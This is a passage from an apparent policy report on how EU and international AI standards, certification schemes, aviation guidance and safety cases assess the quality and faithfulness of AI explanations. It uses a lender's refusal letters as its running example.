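| ISO/IEC 12792 | A classification | Types of information, not their accuracy |
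| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Guidance | Discusses evaluation, no required minimum |
| DIN SPEC 91528 | A method for deriving requirements | Left to the user |

### The European drafts

None of these documents gives a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's rules on transparency. Writing standards that do is the job of JTC 21, a committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its main project on explanations has changed several times.

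In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described a single draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The number prEN 18229-2 belonged to a draft on accuracy and robustness. By March the committee had begun to divide the first draft, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian listing, had transparency and human oversight together as part 3. By July logging was part 1, transparency part 2 and human oversight part 3. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as part 4. Depending on its date, a reference to "prEN 18229-2" in an older contract or article may therefore concern accuracy rather than transparency.

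On 28 May 2026, the logging draft went out for public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The sample text in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows how specific these drafts can be. The system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, and the provider "shall" use a table of risks to determine how much traceability the system needs. If a possible harm is irreversible, for instance, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

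Logs make explanations easier to check, though they aren't explanations themselves. If the bank has kept the applicant's data and the exact version of the model, an assessor can rerun the application a year later and test the reasons in the letter. Without those records, the assessor couldn't apply even a perfect measure of faithfulness to old decisions.

The transparency part matters most here, and it seems to be behind the other two. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, still called it a draft on 3 November. According to the public abstract from StandICT.eu, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency in every sector. The abstract doesn't mention explanations, a measure or a test. Ongoing drafts are confidential, so a lender that wants to know more has to go through its national standards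 body or wait for the public enquiry.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, so nobody is writing a harmonised standard for it under this request. Even a finished transparency standard wouldn't cover a letter telling an applicant why they were refused.

### Testing for automation bias

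The human oversight draft looks more promising. DIN made the English text available in Germany on 7 August, and the German enquiry ran until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's table of contents lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on "testing for automation bias". Article 14 only requires providers to enable staff to remain aware of the bias, so a duty to test would go beyond the wording of the law.

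The clause could also provide an indirect test of explanations. Loan officers see the model's recommendation with its reasons, and persuasive reasons may make them accept more of the model's mistakes. If the provider has to run the test on the interface that officers use, the result will include this effect. No other clause in these documents seems to come as close to requiring a test of how explanations affect people's decisions.

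A usable test of automation bias has to specify a comparison group, a sample size and which errors to plant. Suppose a tester plants 100 wrong refusals and the officers go along with 30. If officers who see the same files without a recommendation refuse 22, the recommendation accounts for only about eight of the 30 mistakes, so the 30% figure overstates automation bias. To detect a difference between 30% and 22% reliably, the tester would need about 470 independent decisions in each group. The tester also has to choose which errors to plant, and a supplier would prefer obvious ones.

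The draft probably doesn't settle all this, because its testing clause takes up less than a page. Both clauses on automation bias begin on page 21, as does the next one, on helping staff interpret outputs. The testing clause may require a test but leave the design to the provider. If so, two providers could both comply with tests that aren't comparable.

The clause on interpretation covers support and training for "designated persons", meaning the staff who oversee the system. The draft's separate clauses on letting these staff disregard, override or reverse an output are functional requirements, which a tester could check quickly.

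### Why the standards are late

The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. By the autumn of 2025 the drafts were so far behind that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the organisations could skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. They hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A new calendar in December, reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), set strict time limits for resolving comments.

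The enquiry on prEN 18286, the draft quality management standard, closed at the end of January 2026. The draft drew 1,288 comments and failed on both voting criteria, the number of national members in favour and the population they represent. After the committee worked through the comments, the draft went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision.

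EN 18286, the standard discussed in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), sets requirements for how a provider organises its work, and it mainly supports Article 17, on quality management. It changes very little for explanations, because a bank can follow it closely and still have a model whose explanations are poor.

The episode gives some idea of how long the transparency standard might take. Eight and a half months passed between the end of the enquiry on EN 18286 and the standard's citation. If an enquiry on transparency closed at the start of March 2027 and the remaining steps took as long, providers would have a harmonised standard in mid-November, about two weeks before the high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring. A successful enquiry could shorten this. But EN 18286 attracted over a thousand comments even though it covers management processes and doesn't have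 to specify how accurate an explanation must be. A draft with thresholds would give members more to disagree about.

### Who gets to decide

The rush has also made an older complaint more pressing. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, argued to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting, and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. It had asked the Commission for some of these documents in May 2025, and the Commission answered that the department responsible didn't receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations, although seven of its officials have observer status in JTC 21.

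The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho acknowledged that the Commission had clarified its monitoring but considered that important issues remained, particularly about openness. The EU's top court has ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but it hasn't decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

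The inquiry is relevant to who should set a threshold, though it didn't cause the delays. Whether 80% or 95% of refused applicants should get accurate reasons depends partly on how much errors harm them and how much accuracy costs lenders. Engineers have no special authority on that question. If lenders and software companies choose the number in a closed meeting, applicants have good reason to want to know who attended.

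The Commission regards standardisation as a private, market-driven activity and says it can't interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the rules and matches the law. Before it cites a standard, it checks whether the text guarantees the level of protection the law requires. It will have little basis for this check when a standard covers explanations, because the law contains no measure of their quality.

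### One word with several meanings

Part of the trouble is that "transparency" can refer to different properties. VDE's article takes its definition from ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a report on testing AI-based systems, which defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". The article then quotes Article 13, which requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output.

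Standards define transparency in ways that can rank the same two lenders differently. One hypothetical lender publishes its model's code, parameters and training data but gives applicants no reasons. Another keeps all of this secret but sends every refused applicant an accurate list of reasons in plain language. The first is far more transparent under TR 29119-11. The second is more transparent under IEEE's definition, which calls for honest information in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Under ISO/IEC 25059, the ranking depends on what counts as "appropriate information".

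"Explainability" has a similar problem. TR 29119-11 defines it as a level of understanding, which a tester can measure only by testing people. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI, defines it as the system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A tester might try to assess that by inspecting the system. A contract that only requires "transparency and explainability according to international standards" would let the supplier pick the easiest combination of definitions. DIN SPEC 91528 has an annex on different definitions of transparency, which should help buyers notice the problem, but buyers still have to choose a definition.

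### Methods and paperwork

A list of methods can't serve as an acceptance criterion either. A requirement to use one of the methods in TS 6254 would break NASA's rule against prescribing the means, and a supplier could meet the requirement while giving applicants the wrong reasons.

Documentation has a different weakness, which is that a system card can be complete and correct whatever score it reports. If the lender's card accurately reports "faithfulness correlation: 0.4", an assessor who checks only the paperwork would pass it, just as they would if the score were 0.9. The card is still useful because a buyer can compare suppliers and question the 0.4, and a developer who has to publish a number has some reason to improve it.

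### Can one standard cover every use?

Standards writers can reply that a horizontal standard, which applies to all sectors, can't set thresholds for every use. A doctor who reads a scan, a bank customer and an accident investigator need different explanations, and errors have different consequences for them. The original European project reflects this view. DIN describes it as combining "high-level horizontal requirements" with a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications.

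The reply is right about single numbers, but it depends on someone writing the sector standards to fill the gaps. The major JTC 21 projects on Portail Qualité's July list include guidance for critical digital infrastructure, but nothing for credit scoring.

Horizontal standards can also set graded thresholds. IEC 61508, the general standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, applies across industries and defines four levels of safety integrity. For functions in continuous use, the third level allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and the fourth fewer than 10⁻⁸. The required level depends on the risk in the particular application. The European logging draft does something similar on a smaller scale by tying the retention period to the type of harm.

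Safety engineers could do this because they agree on what a dangerous failure is and how to count failures. Software failure rates are hard to establish in advance, so for software even IEC 61508 relies largely on tables of recommended development techniques, which are a good precedent for the lists of methods in TS 6254. This suggests that the main obstacle to setting graded thresholds for explanations is the lack of an agreed measure.

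Measures already exist for some narrow claims, and a horizontal standard could use them now. One clause might read: "If the system states that a change to the input would change the output, the system shall produce the stated output when a tester makes that change." For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, a threshold of 100% is reasonable in a bank, a hospital or a factory, because the system can be rerun to check each statement. Language models that sample their answers would need a tolerance and a fixed number of runs. In a bank, for example, the clause wouldn't guarantee that the change is useful to the applicant, or that the bank has mentioned the most important change.

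## What certification and audit schemes check

Certification bodies already offer AI certificates, so a lender can seek one without waiting for a standard on explanations. However, these bodies often examine the company rather than anything its customers read.

### Four kinds of certificate

A certificate can cover a management system, a development process, a product or a person. For the lender, they would differ roughly as follows:

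| Subject of the certificate | What the assessor examines | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Policies, responsibilities, internal reviews | The reasons in the letters to applicants |
| Development process | How the team collected data, trained the model and tested it | The reasons, if the process includes no valid test of them |
| Product | One version of the model, against stated criteria | Anything outside the criteria, and next month's version |
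| Person | An employee's knowledge and skills | Any letter the employee didn't check |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard that describes how an organisation should set up, run and keep improving its management of AI. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, point out that the standard isn't a technical specification for individual systems, so a certified company doesn't automatically comply with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry until February 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC noted that it isn't meant to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

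Suppose the bank gets this certificate. The auditor has seen a policy of giving every refused applicant reasons, a manager responsible for the policy, and minutes of yearly reviews. The letters could still list the wrong reasons if the bank's own procedures don't include a check that would reveal the mistake. A five-person start-up might also send accurate reasons but fail the audit because it has no written policy.

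In a notorious example of this gap, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, audited its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body had no general duty to examine medical devices or make unannounced visits, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

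A management system certificate still has some value, because a bank that records and investigates complaints is more likely to discover that its letters are wrong. The certificate also stays valid when the bank updates its model, because it doesn't cover the model. These certificates usually last three years, with yearly surveillance audits, so a bank that retrains its model every month could keep the same certificate through about 36 versions.

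A draft European standard, prEN 18274, also addresses the competence of professional AI ethicists. It covers their knowledge, skills and attitudes, including their understanding of fundamental rights. ETUC reported in February that the draft had received approval with comments. A competent ethicist might notice that the bank's letters are misleading, but only if the bank provides the letters and the means to check them.

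### A self-certified emotion detector

The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a detailed questionnaire for assessing individual AI systems. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors collect documents and technical data for each criterion, then use this evidence to argue that the system meets it.

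Autischer and colleagues applied the catalogue to RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor's face and software changes the plot of a film according to the emotion it detects. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so they rebuilt its model and then improved the copy.

The rebuilt model chose the right one of four emotions 54% of the time. That accuracy had seemed acceptable, but testing showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% for an even split over four emotions. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for four options.

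| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model | The researchers' verdict on the improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% | Above the 60% minimum |
| Confidence | 27% | 79% | Target met |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 | Target met |
| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not reported | 3.6 points | Acceptable |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not reported | 7.9 points | Acceptable |
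| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 46% | A known limitation |

The researchers concluded that the improved system meets the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They assessed only these two dimensions and, for lack of time, left out others with a similar level of risk. Transparency was one of the four they didn't assess, so the result doesn't show whether the system can explain its outputs. A buyer told that a system "passed the Fraunhofer catalogue" would need to ask which dimensions it passed.

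Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The improved model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. If both figures are averages over the same images, the model is overconfident, and another assessor might count that against its reliability. Accuracy is also more than 22 points lower for people aged 70 and over than for the younger age groups. The researchers couldn't find more training images of older people and reasoned that this group isn't the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses.

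Their most useful finding for explanations is that the catalogue relies mainly on documentation, and the original documentation gave no sign of the low confidence. The same could easily happen with explanations, since a technical file can describe an explanation method correctly even if nobody has tested the method's output.

The exercise also falls well short of the AI Act's conformity assessment. Autischer and colleagues note that the harmonised standards weren't complete, and that the catalogue is neither such a standard nor a substitute for the legal procedure, which ends with an EU declaration of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring after release. It would have to check whether the system's intended use is legal, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety purposes.

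The result is a first-party declaration, as ISO/IEC 17000 defines the term, because the researchers assessed their own system. Self-assessment wouldn't currently satisfy the AI Act for a high-risk system of this kind, because emotion recognition falls under the stricter rule for biometric systems.

### Aviation's 19 explainability objectives

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on explanations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, published a concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 that sets out objectives it expects applicants to meet. Nineteen of these, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19, are about explainability.

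EXP-01 to EXP-09 serve engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The applicant identifies who needs explanations and also documents the methods for producing them, such as saliency maps or local approximations. Most of the other objectives in this group concern monitoring and recording. For example, the system should indicate how confident it is and detect inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. Recordings should let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs before an accident, and on an aircraft they should be stored on a medium that can survive a crash.

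Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover explanations for people who use the system in operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA proposes five attributes to make these explanations assessable. For most of them, it also describes an anticipated means of compliance, a way for the applicant to show that it has met the objective.

| Attribute | Objective | Anticipated means of compliance |
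|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Explanations are clear and unambiguous | The user perceives the explanation correctly, comprehends it and can act on it |
| Relevance | The user can judge whether the decision or action is appropriate | Possible contents, such as the system's goal, its data sources and the weight of each factor |
| Level of abstraction | The amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the user | Concise explanations when time is short, more detail for novices |
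| Timeliness | The explanation comes at the right time, with more on request | Advice on explaining before, during or after an action |
| Validity | The applicant ensures that the explanation is valid | None |

The missing entry, validity, is the most important one for certification because it is the attribute closest to faithfulness. Suppose a cockpit assistant recommends diverting to another airport and cites bad weather at the destination, but the model made the recommendation because of the fuel level, not the weather. The explanation can still be clear, concise and on time. The applicant would need a faithfulness test to show that it is valid, and the objective doesn't specify one. The methods listed under EXP-03 don't solve this either, since they include saliency maps, some of which fail basic sanity checks.

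The relevance objective is also ambitious, since a pilot who can use explanations to judge whether a recommendation is appropriate could reject the bad ones and so rely on the system appropriately. But the means of compliance mostly lists what an explanation might contain, so an applicant could include everything on the list without finding out whether pilots catch more errors. EASA also expects that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, which is realistic but risky because those users are probably the least likely to look for a mistake.

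The need for these explanations grows as a system takes over more of the work, but disappears for a fully autonomous system because it has no end user. This limits how far the aviation guidance can serve as a model for other sectors. A fully automated lender would have no loan officers, but applicants would still want to know why it refused them.

### Restricting use and handling changes

EASA partly makes up for limited experience and missing means of compliance by restricting where applicants can use machine learning. At first, it will exclude machine learning from the most critical functions. For aircraft equipment, this rules out assurance levels A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Similarly, a bank could limit a model with unproven explanations to small loans.

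The concept paper also goes further than a general instruction to reassess after changes. It distinguishes four ways to reuse an approved model, and lists which development objectives apply again:

| Change | Example | Explainability objectives that apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Approval for a different airport | EXP-03 to EXP-09 |
| Application | A detector of aircraft also has to detect drones | EXP-01 to EXP-09 |
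| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | EXP-03 to EXP-09 |
| Computing platform | New hardware on board | EXP-04 to EXP-09 |

A lender's contract could include a similar table. Moving the scoring model to a new server might require only rerunning stored applications to confirm that their scores and reasons haven't changed. Retraining it on new data would require new accuracy tests for the reasons. But EASA's table covers only the development objectives, so it doesn't specify when a certification applicant must show again that the explanations given to a pilot are valid.

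### The state of aviation rulemaking

EASA can refer to the concept paper in individual certification projects, but the paper isn't definitive guidance. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as a response to the part of the AI Act that includes Articles 13 and 14.

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's terms of reference for the project list a wide range of these rules, including those on air crew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and ground handling.

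In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user is remote or absent. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward domain-specific requirements. Waller's timetable in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current phase, which includes rulemaking, running until 2027.

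In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) described the appropriate level of explanation only as "fit for the safety and operational context". But the paper also proposes a useful principle for deciding when AI tools used by aviation organisations need qualification (formal approval for their use). A tool may not need it if somebody fully and independently verifies the output, but does need it if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. The degree of qualification then depends on the risk.

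The same principle would work well for explanation software. A developer who uses SHAP to look for bugs and confirms each finding by rerunning the model doesn't need a certified version of SHAP. The case for certification is much stronger when a bank automatically sends SHAP's top three reasons to applicants, because nobody checks them first.

### Explanations as evidence about the model

Some researchers want to use explanations to certify models, instead of certifying the explanations. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares this to a structural inspection, which can show why a structure holds and not just that it has held so far. Under the proposal, assessors would compare explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws, and examine how explanations change under unusual or extreme conditions. They would also treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain.

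Checking explanations against known physics could help engineers find faults, but it can serve as evidence for a certificate only if the explanations are faithful to the model. If an explanation conflicts with a conservation law, the model may have learned bad physics, or the explanation may misdescribe a good model. A method that produces physically plausible explanations for any model would be worse, because its explanations would always pass the check. An assessor would therefore have to validate the explanation method first, for example on models with planted errors.

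### What is being prepared for correctness

Certification of correctness is further along. According to ETUC, ISO and IEC were holding a ballot until 29 April 2026 on a new project, ISO/IEC 26582, for the conformity assessment of an AI system's functional correctness. The project would build on the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059. ISO/IEC 42107, a framework for developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, was at the committee draft stage and had been approved with comments.

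ETUC's selection of current ISO/IEC projects included guidance on human oversight but no counterpart to 26582 for explanations. The selection wasn't complete, so such a project may exist. ISO/IEC 25059 also includes transparency, so a project on explanations could start from the same quality model.

Certifying a model's explanations would be harder than certifying its accuracy. A tester can compare a model's tumour diagnoses with biopsy results, but has no similar reference for checking whether the region highlighted on a scan influenced the diagnosis.

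A scheme for assessing correctness might still cover counterfactual explanations, since a tester can check them by rerunning the model. This could be done without a general definition of a good explanation.

### Would two assessors agree?

The emotion recognition study can't show how often independent assessors would reach the same verdict, because one team did the whole assessment. But a second team might judge several questions differently, such as whether a racial gap of 7.9 points is acceptable and whether poor accuracy for older people matters in an art installation.

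Testing laboratories check for differences in their results through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares what they report. A scheme for explanations could give several assessors the same model and the same set of reasons for its outputs, some of them deliberately wrong. If only some assessors find the wrong reasons, the organiser can check whether they used different settings or judged the same evidence differently.

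A high rate of agreement isn't enough by itself. Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 systems and each passes 90. They would agree on about 82 even if they made their decisions independently at random. If they actually agree on 90, a standard correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In this example, at least one assessor fails 15 of the systems, but they both fail only five. A supplier that failed with one assessor would have a good chance of passing with the other.

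Fixing the settings in advance would improve agreement, but the assessors could still agree on the wrong reasons, so the organiser needs to plant known reasons to check the assessors' answers against.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a way to assess explanations without giving them one overall score. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators, for example, require one for offshore oil and gas installations. The operator makes the argument and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

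Explanation quality could be one claim in such a case. The lender might claim that its letters help refused applicants correct errors and improve their next application, and support this as follows:

1. **The letters follow the lender's published rule.** An assessor recomputes the reasons in 500 randomly chosen letters and finds no mistakes, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of letters depart from the rule.
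2. **The rule selects entries that matter to the decision.** Tests show how often correcting the listed entries would have led to approval.
3. **Applicants understand the letters.** A sample of applicants can predict which changes would raise their score.
4. **The evidence applies to the current model.** The lender repeats the first two tests after each update, and the third when the letters change substantially.

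A reviewer can challenge each step separately. For instance, the second step might fail for applicants whose problems interact, even if the average result is good. The lender could then change the rule or limit its claim to other applicants. The structure also shows what an update affects, so the lender doesn't have to repeat everything each month.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. One example is the British Nimrod aircraft that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

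A lender could make the same mistake if it assumed that its letters were accurate because few applicants had complained. Most applicants can't tell when a reason is wrong, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence. It would be better to pay an independent team to look for letters with wrong reasons, give the team access to the model, and include its findings in the safety case.

Safety cases also don't remove the need for thresholds. If correcting the listed entries would have led to approval for 70% of applicants, the reviewer still has to decide whether that is enough, and two reviewers may disagree. In the safety case, the lender can explain why 70% is reasonable for small loans, for example, and what it does for the other 30%. But a regulator that wants consistent decisions across hundreds of lenders would probably have to set a minimum itself.
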